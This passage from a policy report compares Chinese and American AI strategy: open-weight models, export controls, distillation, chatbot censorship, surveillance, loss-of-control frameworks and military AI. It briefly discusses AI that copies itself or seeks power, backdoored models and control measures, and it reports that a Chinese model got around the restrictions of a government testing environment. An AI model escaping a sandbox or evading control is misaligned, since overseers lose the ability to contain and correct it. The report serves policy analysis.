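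However, published models are hard to charge for, since anyone can run them. Chinese developers have coped partly by keeping prices low. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, China's top model until July 2026, cost about $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), compared with about $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By October 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had become the most widely adopted open-weight model family in the world. Osaji also cites an industry estimate that up to 80% of developers who use open-weight tools build on Chinese models.

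The Chinese state also benefits from open models. Any hospital or factory in China can run a published model without asking an American company, and Chinese labs can learn from each other's work instead of repeating it. The foreign ministry's 2024 plan for AI "capacity-building" offers developing countries open models and expertise. The state supported openness before the chip shortage, making open source one of the four basic principles of its 2017 national AI plan.

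Publishing Chinese models makes their foreign users more independent of America without making them very dependent on China. Osaji describes this as a bid for dominance through adoption, but a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using that version forever, whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides later. China can withhold the next version, which gives it some influence, but much less than Washington has over chips.

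### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreigners through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry exempted technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. It said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

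A country that is far behind has little worth withholding, so it loses almost nothing by being open and gains users. As it nears the frontier, it has more to lose by letting rivals copy its work. The draft may therefore be a sign that Beijing is changing its strategy as it catches up, not its goal. A government that wanted independence and influence all along could favour publication when it trailed by a year, then want a veto once the gap had narrowed to three months.

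The exemptions suggest that Beijing hasn't turned against open models yet. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro within weeks of the announcement. A better test would be a Chinese model that beat every American one, or that was unusually good at hacking. If officials refused permission to publish it, that would show either that they valued openness mainly as a way of catching up or that they had become more worried about misuse. Their treatment of an equally capable but harmless model could help show which explanation was right.

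### Learning from American models

China's independence is also incomplete in software. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

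*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger model's answers, as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, Chinese labs need American models as well as American chips, and would struggle to take the lead through distillation because it works less well without a stronger model to copy. If the other two are right, losing access to American models would slow Chinese labs but not stop them.

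### American chips and magnets

The United States also wants self-reliance, but for different inputs. American companies design the best AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade or invade. Congress set aside $39 billion in 2022 for grants to build chip factories at home. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chipmaker with its own advanced factories. TSMC is building a cluster of factories in Arizona.

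The United States depends directly on China for rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors, hard drives and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. After Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for a week. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price nearly twice the going rate in China.

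That guarantee follows the same reasoning as Beijing's limits on the H200. Both governments are paying more, or making their companies do without foreign products, so that a domestic supplier can survive against a better or cheaper foreign competitor. The American goal is narrower. Washington can rely on allies for much of what it doesn't make, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, while no country friendly to China makes chips that could replace Nvidia's. Bessent said in November that the United States doesn't want to separate its economy from China's: "We just need to de-risk".

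Both governments also want other countries to depend on them, so their goals conflict. Lutnick hopes to get Chinese developers "addicted", which can't happen if Beijing gets its independence, and China will lose much of its hold over American factories if MP Materials and its competitors can supply them. Neither country will stop depending on the other soon. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", and the United States will need years to build enough refineries and magnet factories.

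## Political order at home and human control of AI

Self-reliance keeps a country's AI out of foreign hands. Officials in Beijing and Washington also want AI under control at home, which can mean three things. *Content control* means that a state decides what AI may say to the public and which companies may offer it. *Surveillance* means that a state uses AI to watch and govern people. *Human control* means that people can direct AI systems and stop them when they need to.

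A government can censor AI without keeping it under human control. A chatbot that never mentions the 1989 Tiananmen massacre might still copy itself onto someone else's server. Human control also doesn't prevent repression, since an AI system that always obeyed its operators would be very useful to a secret police force. Censorship and loss of control also affect rival countries differently. Chinese content control does Americans little harm unless they want to sell chatbots in China, whereas an AI system that escaped from a Chinese lab could endanger people anywhere.

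### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which usually refers to accidents, and "security", which usually refers to attacks, so translators have to choose. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. Its Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title, but CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they thought the drafters were more concerned with accidents than with deliberate abuse.

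The standard lists 31 "safety risks" in training data and AI output. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and also includes separatism, pornography, discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical information. Nothing on it is about AI acting against its operators' wishes. But under "model training safety", the drafters tell developers to judge a model by the safety of its output and to check it regularly for back doors, hidden flaws that could make it disobey its operators. *Anquan* therefore rules out both a model that calls for the Communist Party's overthrow and one that someone has secretly tampered with.

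Chinese experts sometimes deliberately combine different meanings of "AI safety". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the internet regulator's website that China's 2025 safety framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). A Chinese official who promises "AI safety" may therefore have any of these three goals in mind.

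### China's rules for chatbots

China wrote most of its binding rules on AI to protect regime security, meaning the survival of the ruling party. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that concern about political content has been the main reason for these rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

China regulates AI through separate laws, regulations and standards rather than a single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. These include the generative AI measures of August 2023. Under those measures, a company offering a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By 28 February 2026, the national registry had 796 services and local offices had registered 481, according to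 Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The local entries are mostly apps that run on a model already in the national registry.

The fine for skipping registration is only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,400 to $14,000. The CAC can also take the service down, which is a larger threat. App stores must check that an app complies before they list it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The founder of one service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated.

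Companies preparing to register can use the tests in the standard. They must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks before any outside filtering. The recommended method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly.

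Companies also need 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that refuses every political question would fail, so companies have to teach the model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than teaching it to refuse.

Chinese regulators have kept adding rules, and *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) describes tougher enforcement this year. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). According to a University of Cologne analysis, companion chatbots must remind people to take a break after two hours, and their makers need a security assessment at launch and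 again at one million registered users. In October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

These rules limit the training data Chinese companies can use, take up staff time and slow development somewhat. They probably also make the products less useful to anyone who wants frank answers. It is hard to say how large these effects are. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Chinese labs have also come within a few months of the frontier with the rules in force.

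Beijing has also tried to make its content controls less burdensome, though it has never offered to give them up. According to Just Security, it loosened ideological controls to revive the economy and attract venture capital. The final rules on companion chatbots were softer than the draft in several respects, although they ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

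### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence on surveillance predates the chatbot era. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China in the 2010s. They combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also collected the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

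Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads local police to buy AI. Purchases rose, mostly in the quarter just after the unrest. But fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for AI, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather could predict. Weather affects whether people take to the streets, but presumably has little direct effect on police budgets. The results were similar.

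They then tested whether the technology worked. Weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police agencies with more facial recognition also hired fewer new officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

Finally, Beraja and colleagues followed each firm after its first police contract from a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, the firm was producing about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the growth was in commercial software, and firms became three times as likely to start exporting.

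The contracts contain no stated motive, so Beraja and colleagues inferred a political one from their timing. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability or that repression is the main source of its innovation. Many of the new products were modest improvements. The technology also has limits. Protests against COVID restrictions spread through many Chinese cities in November 2022 despite the cameras.

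*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. There is less evidence about language models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring social media. This suggests that those users were interested in using language models for surveillance, but it does not show that they succeeded.

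For facial recognition, regime security and economic growth supported each other, because police contracts gave firms money and data that they could use to make other products. Chatbots are more awkward for Beijing because, unlike cameras, they can expose millions of people to statements the Party doesn't want them to hear, so the Party has to put effort into restraining them.

### What American governments want AI to say

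The Trump administration has also tried to influence the politics of chatbots. Its 2025 AI Action Plan proposed using federal purchasing to curb "ideological bias" in language models, and removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's framework for managing AI risks. An executive order that July required agencies to buy only models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

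Just Security treats this as a counterpart to China's vetting of models for socialist values, because both governments use AI policy to project a worldview. The similarity has limits. A company that ignores Washington's order loses federal contracts but can still sell the same chatbot to everyone else, while one that ignores Beijing's rules can lose the whole Chinese market. The First Amendment would also make it hard for Washington to impose anything like China's list of 31 risks.

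American officials hope to spread their values abroad. In May 2026, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Those models could conflict directly with Beijing's content control, but only if they reach people in China.

The larger domestic fight is over who may regulate AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) argues that a president can't block a state law by executive order. Trump's order instead pressured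 states by directing the Justice Department to sue them and threatening to withhold some of their federal broadband money.

The executive order was partly about what AI models say. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers. But the order's main aim was to spare companies from following fifty sets of state rules, which has more to do with speed and profit than with political order.

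Six months after Trump tried to stop them, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that in late October 2026 Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law and the dispute over Colorado's law was in court.

### Which risks come first

Chinese policy documents discussed loss of control before Xi did. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 2.0, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

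Framework 2.0, which is not binding, covers nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer say these range from political content and lost jobs to terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The framework advises developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" and a one-click way to take charge in extreme situations. It also recommends that humans keep the final say at critical stages.

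In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more detailed guidelines for AI agents. Under these, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final decision. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led group was also building a safety benchmark for large models by July, though the concerns it addressed included data leaks and AI's tendency to make things up.

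In September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. In the preface, TC260 first warns of automated, large-scale cyberattacks and then of digital failures that spread into the physical world. Looking further ahead, it warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. It also calls innovation the "first priority".

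Cyberattacks probably come first partly because of American models. The day before TC260 published the new framework, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Chen was worried about AI that does exactly what a hostile operator wants, which better human control would not prevent.

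American federal policy also ranks security risks above loss of control. The 2025 AI Action Plan assigned two Commerce Department bodies to test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, nuclear and other weapons. The plan does not use the phrase "AI safety", but it calls for research on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Just Security found the American plan more specific about frontier risks than the global action plan China released the same month, because the American plan named the risks and the agencies responsible.

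The plan left companies free to decide how to manage those risks, and the safety agreement that five of them made with the administration in September 2026 is voluntary. California has gone further with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that the AI Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in the Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also covers loss of control.

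| Measure | Risks given most prominence | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures and 2025 standard | Political content | Register public services, filter training data, test answers |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Cyberattacks | Nothing by law, though regulators may judge them by it |
| China's 2026 agent guidelines | Improper behaviour by agents | Be able to detect and block it, leave final decisions to users |
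| America's 2025 AI Action Plan | Cyberattacks and weapons | Nothing by law |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes, including loss of control | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |

China's voluntary guidance may become binding. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described Framework 3.0 as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. China has already done so with the labelling of AI-generated content.

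China's binding rules also have a gap. They apply to services for the public, so they largely exclude a model that a lab uses only for its own research. If AI is improving itself, as TC260 warns, people could first lose control of it inside such a lab.

### What the public thinks

Americans are more worried about AI than their federal government is. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

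In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found a similar regional pattern across 32 countries, with more excitement in Asia and more nervousness in North America.

The Chinese figures should be read with some caution. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Someone can like AI products and still fear superintelligence, so the question about benefits is a poor guide to Chinese views on loss of control.

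Public opinion helps explain why American states keep passing AI laws against the president's wishes, but not why federal policy favours faster AI development than most voters want. Chinese leaders face less visible public pressure to slow down, so public opinion can't explain their growing interest in the risk of losing control of AI.

### Is Beijing's safety language sincere?

The cynical explanation for that interest is that China trails at the frontier. If American labs slowed down to be safe, Chinese labs could catch up. Beijing would therefore have a reason to warn about runaway AI, and would give up nothing by doing so, even if nobody there believed in the danger.

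But a government using this tactic should be asking for a slowdown, and Beijing isn't. When Anthropic called for one, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*. The newspaper may have been reacting to the company as much as to the idea, since Anthropic also wants Washington to restrict China's access to chips. Still, the response would be odd if China were hoping to talk its rival into slowing down.

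Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0, despite its English translation, was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and companies. Officials released it at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that they launched Framework 3.0 at the same annual event. Officials would have little reason to give Chinese engineers dozens of pages of advice if they only wanted to mislead Americans.

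A harder test of what Beijing cares about is how much it burdens its own companies, since a government has little reason to burden its industry over a risk it doesn't care about. Content control passes this test easily, because Chinese firms lose data, time and sometimes whole products to it.

Beijing does much less to protect human control of AI. The framework is voluntary, and China's standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments. The AI clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, created no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment. Moonshot still published the more capable K3.1 Pro in October, and Beijing has not publicly held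 back any frontier model over concerns about loss of control.

Some Chinese companies have accepted limits on their models. AI Safety in China reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Both companies may have lost users as a result. Unless officials asked for these steps, they are better evidence of the companies' aims than of Beijing's.

Low spending on a risk can also reflect a belief that it is far away. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it thought the danger was unlikely to arise soon. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in the spring that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that officials hadn't made up their minds about it.

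The Party does have a selfish reason to care, because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would also have escaped the Party's. Most likely, Beijing's concern is sincere but it has so far been unwilling to give up much for human control. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic, and rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*).

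### The same test for Washington

The leading country, by contrast, has an incentive to play down any risk that would require it to slow down, and to stress risks it can reduce by restraining others. American statements fit this pattern fairly well. Bessent said in May that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors". That is a sensible aim, since terrorists with AI would threaten both countries, but American labs could pursue it without slowing development.

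The US federal government has sacrificed no more than Beijing to keep AI under human control. It relies on a voluntary agreement and is trying to remove state rules that impose costs. Its chip export controls have cost Nvidia a great deal, but they also hold back Chinese labs, so a government with no interest in safety might impose them too. The best counter-evidence is Bessent's disclosure that officials have been consulting Google and OpenAI about when to release new models. A release delayed for safety reasons would be a real sacrifice, but Bessent didn't say the talks had led to one.

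California imposes only a small cost. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with a capital budget of $160 billion a year spends in under four minutes. Anthropic gave up more when it withheld Mythos from the public in April, but it was trying to keep the model from hackers and was not acting out of fear of losing control of it.

Each government could produce much better evidence without waiting for the other. Washington could make the September agreement binding. Beijing could make companies test their chatbots for loss of control, and it wouldn't need a new agency to do so, because the CAC already makes them test for subversion before launch.

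## Military uses and the wars each side prepares for

A government that wants people to stay in control of AI may still want AI in its weapons. China and the United States both want it in theirs, and each is preparing for a possible war with the other over Taiwan. China would fight that war much closer to home, and the two countries would have different reasons for fighting. American forces also have to be ready for wars elsewhere.

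### Taiwan in each side's plans

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy about 130 kilometres off the Chinese coast, as part of China. It treats Taiwan as one of the "core interests" on which it refuses to compromise, according to the Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, concentrates on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula and includes Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks the PLA expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, even if the United States intervenes.

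The 2027 date is a deadline for being ready, and Beijing may have no plan to attack then. Beijing hasn't published the requirements for its 2027 goals, so the Pentagon has inferred much of them from Chinese military writings. The Pentagon also has some interest in making the threat sound urgent, because Congress sets its budget.

Beijing sees unification with Taiwan as a goal in itself, while Washington wants to keep the island out of Beijing's hands more as a means to other goals. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, though it does have one to defend Japan and the Philippines. The Pentagon says it aims to stop any country in the Indo-Pacific from dominating America or its allies. If China held Taiwan, its navy could reach the open Pacific more easily, and Beijing might control TSMC's chip factories. So the two governments would be in conflict over Taiwan even if neither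 had AI.

Distance affects what each side needs. The PLA can fight from home, and the Pentagon thinks PLA strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the Chinese mainland. The PLA's main problem is finding American ships, submarines and aircraft before they can interfere. American forces have to cross an ocean, survive those strikes and stop an invasion, while keeping enough in reserve for Europe, Korea and the Middle East.

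### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide their modernisation into three stages. Mechanization means adding machines such as tanks and warships, informatization means connecting them through networks, and "intelligentization" means adding AI. In intelligentized warfare, AI sorts the data from the networks, helps commanders decide what to do and controls unmanned weapons. The PLA's core concept for fighting this way is "multi-domain precision warfare", which should work roughly as follows:

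1. Satellites, ships, radars and drones collect data on the opposing force.
2. AI combines the data and looks for weak points, such as a communications hub that many units depend on.
3. A central command hits those points at once with missiles, jamming and cyberattacks.

If this works, the PLA could paralyse an American fleet without sinking most of its ships.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied what the PLA is trying to buy for this kind of war. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued to companies in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, then read a large subset themselves. Many requests were for ways to find American naval forces on and under the sea, or to counter American satellites. One was for a system to control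 more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, or to make deepfakes for psychological warfare.

The sample leaves out classified purchases and includes no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many were probably experiments. The PLA published them partly to reach companies outside the defence industry, so the sample may overstate its interest in commercial software. A request also doesn't show that the PLA ended up with a working product.

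Still, the requests match the PLA's weaknesses well. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) draw partly on interviews with American, Asian and Australian military personnel who have dealt with the PLA. They call undersea warfare the PLA's "Achilles' heel" and expect it to struggle to hit targets it hasn't planned for. The PLA is asking AI companies for help with both.

The PLA also wants foreign chips. At least seven university laboratories that support it have tried to get advanced chips from Nvidia, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Like Chinese companies, these laboratories seem to want good hardware now more than independence from American suppliers.

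### Inexperienced officers and Party control

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers. These aids can combine reports from many sources, predict an enemy's actions and suggest plans.

The Communist Party wants its officers to be both loyal and competent, and the two aims can conflict. The PLA belongs to the Party, and a political commissar shares command with the military commander. Jones and colleagues think shared command could cause confusion in combat and slow the response to surprises, but Party leaders consider it a strength because it reinforces their control. Xi has also removed many of his most senior officers. Of the six he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remained at the end of January 2026. He was a career discipline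 inspector who had never commanded troops in the field.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of human commanders, and that he hopes machines can compensate for them. If so, Beijing wants military AI partly for regime security, a motive with no obvious American counterpart. But the evidence is indirect. American commanders also want decision aids and haven't been purged on a similar scale, so an army can want such systems without distrusting its officers.

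Lim also searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This was somewhat faster than the growth in articles on AI, which rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted keywords and phrases and did not interpret each article. The results show what the military leadership is willing to commit to in print, which may differ from what officers believe or what they let machines do in exercises.

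Some Chinese officers want to automate more. In *China Military Science* last summer, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, recommended using algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, InternetUA reported. This may not contradict the *PLA Daily*, which accepts that a commander can let machines act within limits if the commander can still intervene. But if the machines act fast enough, the commander may have little chance to do so.

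### Global reach, speed and cheap drones

The public text of the Pentagon's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued in January under the Trump administration's new name for it, doesn't mention China, Taiwan or any other opponent or place. Its author, Secretary Pete Hegseth, wants AI for a military that might have to fight anywhere. Hegseth ordered seven projects, including:

- **Agent Network**, to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target
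- **Swarm Forge**, to test new ways of fighting with AI by pairing elite units with technology companies
- **Open Arsenal**, to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- **GenAI.mil**, to give three million military and civilian staff access to the best American models

Hegseth wants speed above all. New commercial models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and a new board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It is unclear from the strategy whether he meant the alignment of AI systems or agreement between offices, which officials also call alignment. If he meant AI systems, the head of the American military has stated in writing that speed takes priority over human control.

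The Pentagon also wants large numbers of cheap drones. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, three months before the PLA's deadline (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress would normally have to authorise it, but the planners think Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

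Part of the new command's mission is "winning the cost exchange". An army that fires a $2 million missile at a $30,000 drone can lose that exchange even if the missile hits. This is a particular worry in a conflict with China, which now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States, according to a consultancy's estimate in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

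The Pentagon could use cheap drones in many places, but they have an unusually clear purpose near Taiwan, which is to delay an invasion. In 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold up the invaders for about a month while the rest of the American force arrived.

### Deadlines and delegated decisions

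Chinese leaders plan military modernisation in long stages that end in 2027, 2035 and 2049. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo in July 2026 to "gradually build an intelligent military system". Hegseth, by contrast, sets deadlines in days and months. The difference is smaller in procurement, where the PLA often gives its suppliers three to six months and Hegseth gave the seven projects six months to show a first result.

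The two also differ in how much they trust junior people. Hegseth wants small teams to experiment without waiting for approval, whereas the PLA's system of commanders and commissars leaves less room for initiative. AI could let Beijing supervise distant units more closely, so the PLA might delegate less to people and more to machines.

It is harder to say which military would let machines do more. Hegseth wants AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which would prevent a supplier from adding its own ban on, for example, autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive on such weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", without requiring a person to approve every shot. The *PLA Daily*'s position is similar. In a war, both sides would jam each other's communications, and a drone that loses contact with its operator must either act on its own or stop fighting. Neither government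 has published enough about its tests and exercises to show which it would prefer.

### Finding and disabling nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, so nuclear powers hide some of their weapons, mainly on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could make these weapons easier to find by picking out faint patterns in sonar, radar and satellite data. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces more vulnerable.

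This threatens the smaller arsenal more. China has about 600 warheads, by the estimate of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, and the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile. A simple calculation shows how many would survive a first strike:

| Share of warheads destroyed | China has left | The United States has left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 370 |
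| 99% | 6 | 37 |

The United States also has 44 interceptors for shooting down long-range missiles, which would matter far more against 6 warheads than against 60. A real attack would be more complicated, since one missile can carry several warheads and many warheads are in storage. But improving American sensors from 90% to 99% could leave Beijing unsure that it could retaliate, while the same improvement in Chinese sensors would still leave Washington with enough warheads to destroy China's largest cities.

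Beijing can respond by building more weapons, hiding them better or preparing to launch them at the first warning of an attack. Launching on warning would be especially dangerous if the warning were false. The Department of Defense links China's nuclear build-up to its 2027 goal of "strategic counterbalance", which means deterring or restraining a stronger United States. Submarines with longer-range missiles also have less need to sail out past American sensors. In July 2026, China tested what was probably a JL-2, which can reach Hawaii and Alaska from waters near China but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3.

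AI could also help China find American submarines. The PLA's long-term aim is to track them worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. It may mainly want to find the attack submarines that could sink an invasion fleet, but the same sensors could find submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Similarly, if the American navy hunted Chinese submarines during a war over Taiwan, Beijing might think it was losing its means of nuclear retaliation. The PLA is still weak at finding submarines, so China probably has more to fear from submarine tracking than the United States does for now.

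A large arsenal gives less protection against a cyberattack, because a single flaw in a command network could stop hundreds of missiles from receiving their orders. Bessent's fear of a Chinese superintelligence that disables American nuclear weapons is therefore less odd than the warhead numbers make it seem. In a 2018 RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that what a rival believes AI can do matters as much as what it can do. For example, a government that wrongly believes AI can find its submarines may put its other missiles on higher alert.

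### Different wars, the same purchases

A Reuters review of research papers, patents and procurement records, published by BusinessWorld, found that China's work on target recognition and battlefield decision aids mirrors American efforts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA has asked for a system based on DeepSeek to control groups of unmanned vehicles. Swarm Forge might test something similar. Yet each side could want these systems for a different purpose.

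| Purchase | What China could use it for | What the United States could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aids | Supporting inexperienced officers and supervising distant units | Planning and striking faster than an opponent anywhere |
| Drone swarms | Overwhelming Taiwan's air defences | Stopping an invasion fleet cheaply |
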